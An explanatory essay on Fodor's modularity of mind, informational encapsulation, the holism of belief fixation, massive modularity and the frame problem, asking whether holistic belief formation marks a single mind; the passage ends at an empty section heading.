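# Holistic Central Cognition, Massive Modularity and the Unity of a Mind

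## Modules, central systems and the proposed test of one mind

The modularity of mind is the idea that a mind consists, at least in part, of specialised components for tasks such as recognising faces or analysing the grammar of a sentence. *Modularity* (Samuels 2026) traces the idea to faculty psychology, the tradition from Aristotle onwards that divided the soul into distinct powers such as perception, memory and judgement. Faculty psychology fell out of favour in the nineteenth century, partly because scientists associated it with phrenology, but the rise of cognitive psychology in the 1950s revived interest in it. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) then developed the version of modularity that most later writers either adopt or attack.

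Fodor held that perception and language depend on modules closed off from most of what a person knows, while belief comes from central systems that can draw on all of it. Defenders of massive modularity reply that modules produce reasoning and belief too. This disagreement raises the question of why a person with many specialised abilities ordinarily counts as one believer, while four experts in four offices count as four. One proposal is that a single mind forms its beliefs holistically, with everything it knows able to bear on each of them, and a group of specialists does not. Judging that proposal requires being clear about what a module is, what Fodor contrasted modules with, and what "holistically" means.

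### Nine features of a module

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor declined to define "module". He described a cluster of properties and counted a system as modular if it has them "to some interesting extent", so modularity comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists nine properties, in Fodor's original order.

| Feature | Meaning | Example |
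|---|---|---|
| Domain specificity | The system handles one restricted subject matter | Colour perception; sentence parsing |
| Mandatory operation | The right stimulus starts it, and it runs to the end whatever the person wants | A native speaker cannot hear English as mere noise |
| Limited central accessibility | The person is aware of the result but not of the steps before it | A listener grasps what a sentence means without noticing the analysis of its sounds |
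| Fast processing | It takes about half a second or less | People who repeat speech as they hear it lag by about 250 milliseconds |
| Informational encapsulation | While it works, it cannot use information stored elsewhere in the mind | The Müller-Lyer illusion, described below |
| Shallow outputs | Its results are cheap to compute and fairly general | "Dog" or "chair", but not "proton" |
| Fixed neural architecture | Dedicated brain circuitry carries out the work | Area V4 of the visual cortex, for colour |
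| Characteristic breakdown | Damage can remove this ability and leave the others | Prosopagnosia, the loss of face recognition |
| Characteristic development | The ability appears on much the same schedule in all normal children | Single words at 12 months, complex grammar at 24 |

A system can lack some of the nine features and still be a module, and some of the features matter more than others. Fodor called informational encapsulation perhaps the most important aspect of modularity, and it partly explains several of the others. A system that can draw on very little information has little to search, which helps make it fast. If it has no access to the person's goals, the person cannot stop it, so its operation is mandatory. Encapsulation also helps explain shallow outputs, since richer outputs generally take more computation over more information.

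A system is encapsulated to the extent that, while processing an input, it cannot use information stored in the mind outside its own database. Fodor's example is a parser, which recovers the structure of a heard sentence using only the sound and a stored grammar of the language. Information that a system looks up while it works does not count as part of its input. Otherwise every system would be trivially encapsulated, because anything it consulted would become an input.

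In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length look unequal when the arrowheads at the ends of one point outwards and those at the ends of the other point inwards. The lines still look unequal to a viewer who has measured them and is fully convinced that they match. The viewer's mind contains the correct belief, but the visual system does not use it. McCauley and Henrich (2006), in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability of the Visual Input System*, observe that Fodor consistently cited the persistence of such illusions as a principal form of evidence for encapsulation.

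However, cross-cultural work from the 1960s found that Western adults are more susceptible to the illusion than many other people, and that some hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari are nearly immune to it. Upbringing seems to shape how the lines look. McCauley and Henrich note that these findings concern years of childhood experience and do not show that a belief can alter the appearance of the lines while someone is looking at them. Encapsulation is a claim about the moment of processing, so the findings do not refute it. They mainly count against the idea that vision is innately fixed.

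Speech perception is harder to reconcile with Fodor's account. When experimenters replace one sound in a sentence with a cough, listeners often hear the missing sound anyway. If the damaged word ends in "-eel" and the sentence goes on to mention an axle, they hear "wheel"; if it mentions an orange, they hear "peel". A store of English words could not settle that choice by itself, so the meaning of the rest of the sentence seems to affect speech perception. Some input systems may therefore be less sealed than Fodor thought. Even so, the concept of encapsulation still describes the access to outside information that a system would have to lack to count as a sealed specialist.

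### Input systems and central systems

Fodor divided the mind by function. Sense organs convert light, sound and pressure into signals, from which input systems infer the presence of things such as a dog, a chair or a spoken sentence. Central systems use these results to form beliefs, reason and plan, and pass their decisions on to the systems that produce behaviour. In his *Précis of The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor accepted that perception is inferential and doubted only that it is "arbitrarily sensitive" to what the organism believes and desires. He hypothesised that input systems are modular and central systems are not. In *Moderately Massive Modularity*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who defends a much more modular picture, describes Fodor's view as a minimal modularity of the mind's peripheral systems.

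Two of the nine features, domain specificity and encapsulation, are easy to confuse. According to Samuels, domain specificity restricts the inputs a system can process, and encapsulation restricts the information it can use once processing has started. Either can occur without the other. A face recogniser would be domain specific but not encapsulated if it accepted only faces but could use everything its owner knows, including that her cousin is in Peru this week and so cannot be the woman across the street. A device that checks whether arguments are valid purely by their form would be encapsulated but not domain specific, because it accepts arguments about any subject and uses no facts about that subject.

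Encapsulation is the feature of modules that matters for the unity of a mind, because sealing off each system's information makes the mind a federation. Division of labour alone does not, since specialised systems could still form beliefs holistically if each had access to all the information the others held.

The word "module" has also taken on a looser meaning since 1983. Evolutionary psychologists usually use it for a system with a specific evolved function, whether or not the system is encapsulated. A claim that the mind consists of such modules may therefore leave open how freely information moves among them.

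### A confederation, or somebody in charge

Two short passages from the 1990s give vivid accounts of the rival views. The first is from *The language of the eyes as an evolved language of mind*, the foreword that John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, wrote for a book about autism by the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen. Tooby and Cosmides (1995) wrote that our cognitive architecture resembles "a confederation of hundreds or thousands of functionally dedicated computers", which natural selection designed for the problems of hunter-gatherer life. "Each of these devices has its own agenda", they added, listing devices for recognising faces, acquiring grammar, finding one's way and detecting cheats.

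The devices in their confederation are connected. For example, a mechanism that detects where another person is looking feeds its results to mechanisms that work out what the person wants or believes. They also wrote that each device contributes to the model of the world that an individual experiences as reality, but the foreword has no account of how these contributions come together into one model.

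Fodor pressed on that gap three years later in *The Trouble with Psychological Darwinism*, published in the *London Review of Books* on 22 January 1998. He was reviewing Steven Pinker's *How the Mind Works* and Henry Plotkin's *Evolution in Mind*, not answering the foreword, though Pinker and Plotkin also took the mind to be mostly modules. Fodor's example is the moon, which looks bigger near the horizon. His visual system gets its size wrong, but he does not, because he knows some astronomy. "Who is this I?", he asks, and by what process does it use the astronomy to correct the appearance? Modules by definition work with less than everything the creature knows, and he could not see how there could be a module for integrating the results of all the others. If there is "a community of computers living in my head", he concludes, it needs "somebody who is in charge", and "by God, it had better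 be me". An online page of reading notes, biblio-excerptise's *How the Mind Works*, reproduces the passage.

The joke treats integration and command as one requirement, but either can occur without the other. A manager who acts on whichever of four reports arrives first is in charge but integrates nothing. Components that all read from and write to one common record might combine their information even though none of them directs the rest. The argument from the moon supports only the need for integration. It does not justify positing a little person inside the head who does the integrating, since one could then ask what unifies that person's mind. Fodor's wording in the review is more modest than his punchline. He asks by what "presumably global" computational process the correction happens.

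### Three readings of the holism test

This dispute suggests a possible criterion for counting minds, which can be called the holism test. Under this test, a system is one mind if, or only if, its belief formation is holistic over everything its parts know. In his passage, Fodor criticizes theories of a single person's mind, and the test extends his point to any system.

"One mind" here means a single subject that holds beliefs and acts on them. The holism test does not address whether there is one stream of experience, which is a separate question with its own arguments and evidence. A system might combine all its information without experiencing anything, and a person can have a fully unified visual experience of a room while failing to connect two things she knows.

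The "if and only if" in the test combines two claims, that holism is necessary for one mind and that it is sufficient. A single believer whose beliefs are not formed holistically would refute the first. A system that forms its beliefs holistically but contains several believers, or none, would refute the second. Because "holistic" has at least three meanings, the test has at least six versions.

One part of the proposed test is access, the condition that any stored item could affect any belief. As a necessary condition, it implies that a system with a store of information sealed off from its beliefs is not one mind. Without qualification, this excludes every human being, since the parser's grammar is stored information that nobody can bring to bear on beliefs about the weather. A defender has to limit the condition to beliefs, leaving out the private databases of input systems, and then needs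 an independent way to tell the two apart. As a sufficient condition, access is far too weak. Two friends with telephones can tell each other anything they know, so anything in one head could affect any belief in the other, but they are still two people.

The use reading requires that relevant items actually affect beliefs, most of the time and without special prompting, not merely that they could. A telephone connection is therefore no longer enough to make two people one mind, but a single person can now fail the test. People sometimes know that the shop shuts on Mondays, know that it is Monday, and still walk to the shop, but nobody concludes that they have two minds. The necessity claim holds only as a matter of degree, and its defenders need to say how much failure is too much. The hard case for sufficiency is a couple who reliably tell each other whatever matters. If relevant information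 nearly always flows between them, the use reading may imply that they are one believer.

Evaluation, in which a system judges each belief against its whole set of beliefs, is the most demanding of the three. In the 1998 review Fodor described rational belief formation as finding the strongest and simplest relevant beliefs that fit as much as possible of what one already accepts, and he argued that simplicity and relevance are properties of whole belief systems, not of single sentences. If a mind is one only when it evaluates in this way, human beings may meet the standard very roughly at best. The sufficiency claim faces a different objection. An editor can check each entry of an encyclopedia against all the rest, strike out contradictions and prefer the simpler account without believing the entries, and the encyclopedia believes nothing either. Judging a body of statements as a whole does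 not make them anybody's beliefs, because something also has to hold them as true and act on them.

These readings are also logically distinct. Evaluation implies access, because if the whole set matters to each belief, a change anywhere could make a difference. Access and use do not imply each other. The walk to the shop is a case of access without use, and a system could have use without access if it contained a sealed store whose contents happened never to be relevant to anything.

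### Four facts about Ana

A small invented case shows how one might tell an integrated believer from a federation. It is Tuesday, and Ana is visiting another city. Four components each hold one fact:

- heavy snow is due on Thursday;
- the airport closes in heavy snow;
- Ana flies home on Thursday;
- the medicine she has with her runs out that night.

All four also have the background information that she keeps more medicine at home.

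A reasoner with all four facts can work out a plan. Snow on Thursday and the closure rule mean the airport will be shut. Her flight is that day, so she will still be away on Thursday night. By then her medicine will have run out and her spare supply will be out of reach, so she needs to refill the prescription before she leaves for the airport.

Suppose instead that each component receives the question "Must Ana refill before leaving?", applies its own fact, and passes on only a yes or a no. The weather, closure-rule and flight-booking components have no basis for a yes. The medicine component has the information that Ana's supply ends on Thursday and that she has more at home, but not that she will be stranded, so it also returns a no. Counting the four noes cannot produce the right answer, because none of the verdicts contains the reason for a yes. If the components had passed on their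 facts instead, a fifth component could have drawn the conclusion. That arrangement is close to Fodor's, in which specialists deliver results and central systems put them together.

A right answer does not prove integration, however. The federation would also get Ana's case right if its medicine component recommended a refill whenever fewer than four days of tablets remained and a yes from any component were enough. Changing one fact at a time reveals the difference between this federation and an integrated system.

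| Change to the facts | Airport shut on Thursday? | Ana stranded that night? | Integrated reasoner: refill? | Cautious medicine component: refill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Snow comes on Saturday instead | No | No | No | Yes |
| Airport stays open in heavy snow | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ana flies home on Wednesday | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Medicine lasts until Sunday | Yes | Yes | No | No |

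In the integrated reasoner, the belief about the refill depends on all four facts, while the cautious component's recommendation depends on only one. The table also shows the order in which the beliefs depend on one another. Moving the flight to Wednesday does not change the belief about the airport, but it removes the belief that Ana will be stranded. Giving her enough medicine to last until Sunday removes only the need to refill, because she can then wait for the airport to reopen. An observer who cannot look inside a system can still learn which facts its beliefs depend on by changing the facts and recording what else changes.

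The case tests access and use but hardly tests evaluation, because the four facts are consistent and the reasoner only has to chain them together. It would test evaluation if Ana learned that the airline was still selling seats for Thursday and had to decide, given everything else she believes, whether to doubt the forecast, the closure rule or the airline's competence.

A more serious limit is that a very simple program could pass every row. One line of code that takes exactly these four inputs and recommends a refill when all of them hold would match the integrated reasoner throughout, but it would not be holistic, because its designer chose in advance which facts could matter. A holistic system would have to let facts that nobody had marked as relevant change the plan, such as a pharmacists' strike on Wednesday, a colleague driving to Ana's home town that evening, or a letter from her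 doctor changing the dose.

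## The argument that belief formation is holistic

A pharmacists' strike could change Ana's plan even though nobody had marked strikes as relevant to flights or medicine. In the later part of *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor argued that belief formation in general is open in this way, and that nothing he would call a module could do it. He was discussing belief fixation, the process by which a thinker settles on what to believe from evidence that supports a conclusion without proving it. Philosophers call this kind of inference non-demonstrative. For example, a wet street in the morning is good evidence of rain, but a street-cleaning lorry would also have left it wet.

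### The steps of the argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs Fodor's reasoning as a chain of premises and conclusions. In slightly simplified form it runs as follows:

1. Central systems fix beliefs.
2. Belief fixation is isotropic, meaning that anything the thinker knows could bear on any belief. It is also Quinean, meaning that it depends on properties of the thinker's beliefs taken as a whole.
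3. No informationally encapsulated system can carry out a process that is isotropic and Quinean.
4. Therefore no encapsulated system can fix beliefs.
5. Modules are encapsulated.
6. Therefore belief fixation is not modular, and neither are the central systems that carry it out.

Premise 1 is close to a definition. Vision alone does not determine what a viewer of the Müller-Lyer lines believes, and Fodor calls whatever does determine it "central". Premise 5 comes from his concept of a module. Most of the controversy therefore concerns premises 2 and 3.

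The last step also needs care, because it infers something about the systems that form beliefs from a claim about belief formation. If several systems together fix a belief, the process could draw on anything the person knows while each system uses only part of that knowledge. Each system would then be modular, even though the systems taken together would not be.

### Isotropy

Fodor took his examples from science. In principle, he wrote, "our botany constrains our astronomy", provided that someone can think of a way to connect them. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions two real connections of this sort. The philosopher Louise Antony described one between astronomy and archaeology, and Carruthers described one between solar physics and evolutionary theory.

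In 1859 Charles Darwin estimated that erosion had taken about 300 million years to wear down one district of southern England, which left ample time for natural selection to work in small steps. Three years later the physicist William Thomson, afterwards Lord Kelvin, calculated how long the sun could have been shining if its heat came from matter falling together under gravity. He thought it had probably shone for less than 100 million years. Life on Earth needs sunlight, so a calculation about the sun became evidence against a theory about animals and plants. Conversely, anyone confident that evolution had been slow had a reason to doubt Kelvin's assumption about the source of the sun's heat. That assumption was wrong, as physicists in the twentieth century found that nuclear fusion powers the sun and can keep it shining for billions of years.

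Facts about living things alone, or about heat and gravity alone, would not have been enough to find this conflict. The two bodies of knowledge are connected only by a further belief, that life depends on sunlight. In another case the linking belief might come from any subject, which is why Fodor thought it impossible to say in advance which facts are relevant to a question.

In everyday life too, a fact about one subject can change a belief about a very different one. McClamrock (1989), in *Holism Without Tears*, imagines someone whose friend is urging him to vote Republican. The man notices the brand of coffee his friend has bought and remembers that all decent people are boycotting it. He concludes that the friend is not a good person and that he should not let the friend's arguments sway his vote.

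Isotropy is a claim about which facts could bear on which beliefs. A person who never notices the link between the coffee and the vote still has isotropic beliefs if she could notice it. The claim is therefore hard to refute, but it implies very little about how often people connect distant facts.

### The Quinean property

"Quinean" comes from the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who pictured a person's beliefs as a web. The Quinean property covers simplicity and conservatism. Fodor's 1998 review also treated simplicity as a matter of whole belief systems. A hypothesis is conservative if it disturbs little of what the thinker already accepts.

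Suppose Beth and Carl each keep hens, and each finds them dead one morning in a closed coop. Both consider the hypothesis that a fox killed the hens. Beth lives on a small island where, as far as she knows, there are no foxes. Carl lives beside a wood and believes that foxes come out of it at night unseen.

| What the fox hypothesis requires | Beth | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| A fox could have reached the area | New assumption | Already believes it |
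| It could have stayed there unnoticed | New assumption | Already believes it |
| It could get into the closed coop | New assumption | New assumption |
| New assumptions needed | 3 | 1 |

Carl and Beth are considering the same hypothesis, and the evidence in their coops is alike, but the hypothesis is simpler for Carl because of his other beliefs. It is also more conservative for him, since he can accept it without giving up any belief, while Beth would have to give up her belief that the island has no foxes. If her neighbour has a dog that digs, she will reasonably suspect the dog, since that explanation requires only that the dog got into the coop.

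Now suppose Beth remembers the ferry crew telling her last winter that a fox had run off the boat. The fox hypothesis now needs two new assumptions instead of three, although nothing about the coop has changed. A system with information about hens, claws and door latches but no access to that memory would still count three. This is the reasoning behind premise 3. To establish that an assumption is new, a system has to be able to use any belief that would already supply it, and an encapsulated system by definition cannot access some of those beliefs.

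Counting assumptions is only a rough measure of simplicity, since "a fox arrived and hid" could count as one assumption or two. But Fodor's argument doesn't need an exact measure, only the fact that simplicity varies with what else a person believes.

A process could be isotropic without being Quinean. For example, a clerk might accept any hypothesis that doesn't contradict a statement in his files. Any of those statements could rule out a hypothesis, so all of them are potentially relevant. But he never compares the surviving hypotheses for simplicity, so he would accept both the fox hypothesis and the dog hypothesis.

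### From scientists to everyone else

The examples of botany and solar physics are about how scientists confirm theories, but premise 2 is about how people form beliefs in general. Fodor connected the two by analogy, arguing that scientific confirmation and ordinary belief fixation are similar kinds of inference.

Several critics think Fodor relied too heavily on the analogy between science and individual belief formation. In *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005), a response to Fodor's *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Pinker objects that Fodor credits individuals with what a whole scientific community has achieved over centuries. Carruthers makes a related complaint in *On Fodor's Problem*. He points out that science is public and social, that scientists have books, records and diagrams, and that their theories change over months, years or centuries, whereas an individual's thinking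 is private, often has no such support, and takes seconds.

The dispute over the sun's age illustrates the complaint. Darwin and Kelvin each argued one side in print, and physicists took decades to resolve the conflict. The holistic believer here may be a community and not any of its members. The timescale also matters, because encapsulation concerns only the moment of processing. If one belief takes a year of reading to affect another, that does not show that belief formation is unencapsulated at any given moment.

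However, Fodor's conclusion does not depend on people being as thorough as science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the argument needs central processes to be only relatively global, where "global" means isotropic and Quinean. Beth can remember the ferry in a second or two, without help, and change her mind about the fox. Nothing comparable happens in a parser, or in the visual system of someone looking at the Müller-Lyer lines. Cases like hers support a modest version of premise 2 without appeal to science. The analogy with science added the stronger claim that anything a person knows can bear on each belief, and that she judges her beliefs as one body. Pinker and Carruthers give good reasons to doubt that claim. The psychologist John Morton had already doubted it from introspection alone, writing in *Too little and too latent* (1985) that he could not credit his own belief system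 with the integrity that Fodor claimed for his.

McClamrock adds that actual reasoning, even in science, is much more local than the analogy suggests. He quotes the philosopher Clark Glymour's remark that "Astrophysicists never cite botanical facts, except out of whimsy". McClamrock also finds it hard to think of a time when his political views affected his guess about whether the Boston Celtics would win by enough for a bet to pay off.

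His other evidence is a well-known problem from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In a city, 85 per cent of the cabs are green and 15 per cent are blue. A cab is in a hit-and-run at night, and a witness who gets the colour right 80 per cent of the time in those conditions says it was blue. Most people conclude that it probably was. But out of every 100 cabs the witness might see, he would mistake 17 of the green ones for blue and correctly call 12 of the blue ones blue. The chance that the cab was blue is therefore 12 in 29, or about 41 per cent.

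People who get this wrong have ignored a relevant fact stated in the question. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that ordinary belief fixation takes account of everything a person knows. Still, the failure is different from encapsulation, because the information about the cabs was available to the process that formed the belief, which did not use it. Someone who works through the arithmetic can change her answer about the cab, whereas measuring the Müller-Lyer lines does not change how they look.

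### Sealed parts in an open system

In his main argument, McClamrock accepts Fodor's holism about confirmation but denies that it settles how the mind is built. He starts with a picture of black and white blotches. Most people see nothing in it until they are told that it shows a dalmatian sniffing the ground. Then they see the dog and can say which paw is farthest forward. Background knowledge has changed what they see, so vision appears not to be encapsulated.

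McClamrock suggests an explanation that leaves vision encapsulated. People recognise the word "doctor" faster if they have just seen "nurse", an effect called priming. Perhaps the central systems prime vision from the inside by sending it an image of a dog to test against the blotches. A 1973 experiment by Cooper and Shepard fits this idea. Their subjects took longer to judge whether a letter was normal or mirror-reversed when it was tilted, but the delay disappeared if they learned the angle beforehand and had time to prepare.

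On this account, the visual system uses only the light that reaches the eye, its own rules and the one image it has received. It has no access to the person's other beliefs, but any of them could influence which image it receives. For example, a woman walking at night along a path that she believes is full of dangerous animals will probably prime her vision with an image of a predator. Any of her beliefs can therefore indirectly affect what she sees, even though her visual system has no access to them. McClamrock wants to show that this combination is possible, and does not claim to have established that priming works this way.

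He then proposes that thinking might be organised similarly, as a set of separate domains that pass each other limited pieces of data. Ana's case can illustrate this. An airport component that received the message "heavy snow, Thursday" could, without any knowledge of meteorology, conclude that the airport would close. A medicine component that received "away from home, Thursday night" could recommend a refill without any knowledge of airports. Together, the components would reach a conclusion that depended on all four facts, although no component ever had all four.

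The difficulty is deciding which information to send to which domain. In vision, the person's central beliefs select the image, and McClamrock himself describes that selection as a holistic process, like belief fixation. If central thought consists only of separate domains, no further system is left to do the selecting. Fixed connections would have to be laid down in advance, and news of a pharmacists' strike might have no route to the medicine component. Flexible connections would need something to judge which domains the news concerns, and this is the frame problem, the problem of finding what is relevant without checking everything one knows. So McClamrock shows that a system with open belief formation can contain many sealed parts, but not that it could consist entirely of them.

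His reply is that people do not solve the problem very well. A theory of ideal belief fixation may describe what people would conclude with unlimited memory and time, much as the ideal gas laws describe gases made of particles without size. Real thinkers fall short of the ideal, so a psychologist does not have to explain how they achieve it. The cab problem and the Celtics example fit this reply, but Beth's recollection of the ferry still needs an explanation, as does any other case in which an unforeseen fact rightly changes a belief.

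### What the argument rules out

Goel and Grafman (1993), in *Modularity and the Possibility of a Cognitive Neuroscience of Central Systems*, worry that neuroscientists have taken Fodor's argument to cover more than it does. In their analysis it counts only against subsystems that specialise in a subject matter, are informationally encapsulated, and carry out non-demonstrative inference. Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, divided the mind into powers that shared no machinery, so that music and language would each have their own memory. But systems can share information without sharing machinery, so Gall could be right about the machinery even if every power had access to what the others had learned.

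The argument also allows for general faculties such as memory and attention, because they handle every subject matter. Goel and Grafman conclude that neuroscientists can keep looking for patients in whom damage to one brain area removes one ability but spares a second, and for patients in whom damage to another area does the reverse. That method requires separate procedures or structures for separate abilities, but the procedures may use one another's information.

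### Three ways to resist the conclusion

The Stanford Encyclopedia identifies three ways to block the argument, and they differ greatly in how much of Fodor's picture they give up.

A critic can deny that central processes are global. This is the most ambitious reply, because it would allow central systems to be modules in Fodor's full sense. The critic accepts Fodor's account of modules and his claim that a global process could not be modular, so they must show that ordinary belief formation, much like parsing, is closed to most of what a person knows. Evidence that people often overlook relevant facts is far from enough, because they would have to be unable to use those facts even after a reminder.

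It seems that a single system cannot be both global and encapsulated, because it cannot respond to all the information in a mind while being cut off from most of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this incompatibility as something like a conceptual truth. McClamrock's reply is much more plausible because it concerns a whole and its parts, so that a global system could have encapsulated components. He can then accept that belief fixation is as holistic as Fodor says, and dispute only what follows about the components.

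Carruthers takes the remaining option, which is to deny that modules must be encapsulated in Fodor's sense. He calls Fodor's condition narrow-scope encapsulation and distinguishes it from a weaker wide-scope condition, under which a system can use some outside information while it works but not all. Suppose Beth's reasoning about the hens used a few dozen of her beliefs but not thousands of others. Carruthers could count it as a module if it met his other conditions, but Fodor could not.

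Carruthers accepts that if the thesis of massive modularity is to be plausible, "by 'module' we cannot mean 'Fodor-module'". Jesse Prinz points out that a system with only wide-scope encapsulation is, in Fodor's sense, not encapsulated at all. So Carruthers can accept Fodor's argument as it stands and still call the central systems modular. He and Fodor agree that these systems are less encapsulated than a parser, but disagree about how they work.

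The wide-scope condition is also ambiguous in a way that matters for unity. "Not all outside information" could mean that certain beliefs are permanently out of a system's reach, in which case the mind begins to look like a federation. It could also mean that the system may consult any belief but never consults all of them on one occasion. Isotropy then survives, because each thing the person knows could still make a difference.

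### Fodor's First Law

Fodor did not welcome his conclusion. He summed it up as the "First Law of the Non-Existence of Cognitive Science", which holds that the more global a cognitive process is, the less anybody understands it. He had warned early in the book that convincing arguments against modularity "should be received with considerable gloom".

One of his reasons was his view that specialised brain structure usually accompanies restrictions on the flow of information. So if every central process can use nearly all available information, the brain areas responsible should look much alike, and neuroscientists will have little structure to map onto thought. Goel and Grafman's distinction weakens this reason, because distinct machinery does not require restricted information.

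His more important reason concerned method. He argued that scientists make progress when they can isolate a simple subsystem that behaves alone roughly as it does in place. Unlike a module, a process that depends on the whole belief system cannot be isolated in this way. Someone who wanted to study Beth's judgement about the fox in isolation would have to leave out the ferry, and would get a different judgement. McClamrock replies that psychologists do not need perfectly separable parts. He cites the economist Herbert Simon's idea of a nearly decomposable system, in which the links within components are stronger than the links between them, as with the departments of a company. He thinks psychological research, not philosophical argument, should settle whether central thought is nearly decomposable. Fodor's law describes the state of the science in 1983, and he gave a reason for it, but neither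 proves that the science could not improve.

### From confirmation to one believer

How well the argument supports the holism test depends on what "holistic" means. If it means that any stored belief could affect any other (access), Fodor makes a good case that people's beliefs are holistic, and even Carruthers's version of modularity may be compatible with this. If it means that relevant facts make a difference most of the time (use), the argument offers almost no support, because isotropy concerns only what could make a difference. If it means that each belief is judged against the whole set (evaluation), as the Quinean premise describes, the evidence comes mainly from science, and individual people probably do this only in part.

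Even if Fodor's argument succeeded completely, the test would still lack an essential premise. His conclusion is about how a thinker's beliefs support one another, and it assumes we already know whose beliefs they are. "Everything that the scientist knows" already refers to one scientist, and "the entire belief system" to one person's system. A theorist who uses holism to decide how many believers there are cannot first divide the beliefs among believers and then check whether each set is holistic.

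She needs a further principle, for example that beliefs belong to one mind whenever they can bear on each other's confirmation. That principle would make Kelvin and Darwin one believer, like the two friends with telephones, because Kelvin's beliefs about the sun counted against Darwin's about the age of the living world. A stricter principle might require a single process to weigh all the beliefs together. Its defender would then have to explain what makes something a single process without saying that it takes place in a single mind.

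## Arguments from computation: can a holistic mind be built?

A single process that weighs all of a person's beliefs together may cost too much for any brain or computer to run. Fodor and Carruthers both started from this worry, but they reached opposite conclusions about central thought. Their dispute amounts to a choice among three claims that cannot all be true:

- People form their beliefs holistically.
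- Thinking is computation.
- No computation can be holistic and still finish in the time people have.

Fodor denied that central thought is computation. Carruthers accepted that it is and concluded that it is modular, so he had to give up holism in the strong form Fodor intended. Other philosophers and scientists doubt that holistic computation must be so slow. If they are right, neither Fodor's conclusion nor Carruthers's follows.

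In this debate, "computation" means manipulating symbols by fixed rules that depend only on the symbols' form, not their meaning. This sense comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing, who described a machine that works this way in 1936. A calculator, for example, adds correctly although nothing in it understands numbers. According to the computational theory of mind, thinking works in the same way, by rules that operate on sentence-like representations in the brain.

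### Abduction and local properties

Fodor made his case in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). It concerns abduction, the inference from evidence to the hypothesis that best explains it. Beth's reasoning about her dead hens was abductive, and so is a doctor's diagnosis or a mechanic's guess about a noise in an engine. The argument has six steps:

1. A computation responds only to the form of the representations it operates on.
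2. The form of a representation is a local property, meaning that it stays the same whatever else the thinker believes.
3. Abduction depends on which hypothesis is simplest, most conservative and best supported by the relevant facts.
4. Simplicity, conservatism and relevance are not local, because they change with the rest of the thinker's beliefs.
5. A computation could respond to them only by taking in the thinker's whole body of beliefs, which would cost too much.
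6. Therefore abduction, as people perform it, is not this kind of computation.

Deductive logic gives an example of a local property. A machine can get from "it is cold and wet" to "it is cold" by detecting the word "and", whatever else its memory contains. Simplicity is not local, because "a fox killed the hens" is the same sentence for Beth and Carl but requires Beth to make more new assumptions.

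Step 5 is a reply to an objection. A programmer could write out all of Beth's beliefs, add the fox hypothesis at the end, and treat the result as one enormous representation. The number of new assumptions would then depend on the form of that representation, and a machine could work it out by comparing its parts. Fodor accepted that this makes abduction computable in principle. But someone who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella cannot first go through everything she believes. The point about local properties therefore does not defeat the computational theory on its own, but it does show how much material a computation would need. The rest of the argument depends on how much processing that material would require.

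### The frame problem

Fodor sees this computational burden as the heart of the frame problem, a name first given to a narrower puzzle. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two founders of artificial intelligence, were trying to describe the effects of actions in formal logic. If a robot moves a cup, a complete description has to include the cup's new location. It also seems to need separate statements that the walls are still white, that the door is still shut, and so on for everything that moving the cup does not change. Murray Shanahan and other logicians have since found workable ways to express the general rule that things stay as they are unless something changes them.

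The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the problem its wider meaning with a story about robots. A robot's spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers then build a robot that works out the consequences of its actions. When the bomb goes off, it is still proving that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. They build a third robot that ignores irrelevant consequences, but it sits still, identifying thousands of consequences to ignore, and the bomb goes off again.

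The last robot fails because sorting facts one at a time into relevant and irrelevant still means checking all of them. A person in the room would simply think of the bomb. Fodor thinks abduction raises the same difficulty. If a fact's relevance depends on the rest of what someone believes, it is hard to see how they could know in advance which facts to skip.

### What exhaustive checking would cost

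Suppose a thinker has only 1,000 beliefs, far fewer than any adult has, and wants to know whether they are consistent. The amount of computation this takes depends on how many beliefs she has to consider together.

| Check | Number of cases for 1,000 beliefs |
|---|---|
| Compare one new belief with each old one | 1,000 |
| Compare every pair | 499,500 |
| Compare every group of three | 166,167,000 |
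| Try every combination of true and false | About 10^301 |

A laptop can compare half a million pairs of short sentences in well under a second, but checking pairs would miss some contradictions. Someone might believe that Ana will fly home on Thursday, that heavy snow is due that day, and that the airport closes in heavy snow. Any two of these beliefs are consistent, but all three together are not. A fully general check has to allow for conflicts among any number of beliefs. The crudest method is a truth table, which has one row for every possible combination of true and false. Two beliefs need four rows, three need eight, and each further belief doubles the number.

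Carruthers (2008), in *Las heurísticas simples se encuentran con la modularidad masiva*, the Spanish version of a chapter first published in English, repeats a calculation by the philosopher Christopher Cherniak. A machine that checked each row of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton would not have finished the table for 138 beliefs after 20 billion years.

A program can check beliefs for consistency without working through every row of a truth table. If it finds two beliefs that conflict, it can reject an enormous number of rows at once, and such shortcuts often work well. But computer scientists know of no method that is quick in every case. The same is true when beliefs come in degrees. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks, which represent how the probabilities of many claims depend on one another, is NP-hard. A fast method for every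 such network would therefore also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that computer scientists have tried for decades to solve quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

Cooper's result concerns exact answers in the worst case, but people usually need a good enough answer in an ordinary case, so it is weak evidence that human abduction is impossible to compute. Carruthers himself concedes that intractability has no formal definition that suits psychology. Psychologists have to explain what a brain does in seconds or minutes, and nobody knows the brain's speed or memory capacity precisely, so any judgment that a process needs too much time or memory is provisional.

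Language models carry out something like Fodor's whole-theory computation on a small scale. A standard model repeatedly scores the relation between each word in a text and every earlier word, so each word's contribution depends on the words around it. A text of 1,000 words requires about half a million scores each time. This is feasible because the number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length rather than doubling with each added word. The model does not test every combination of statements for consistency, so this shows that wide sensitivity to context is computationally feasible, but not that full holistic evaluation is.

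### The argument that thought must be modular

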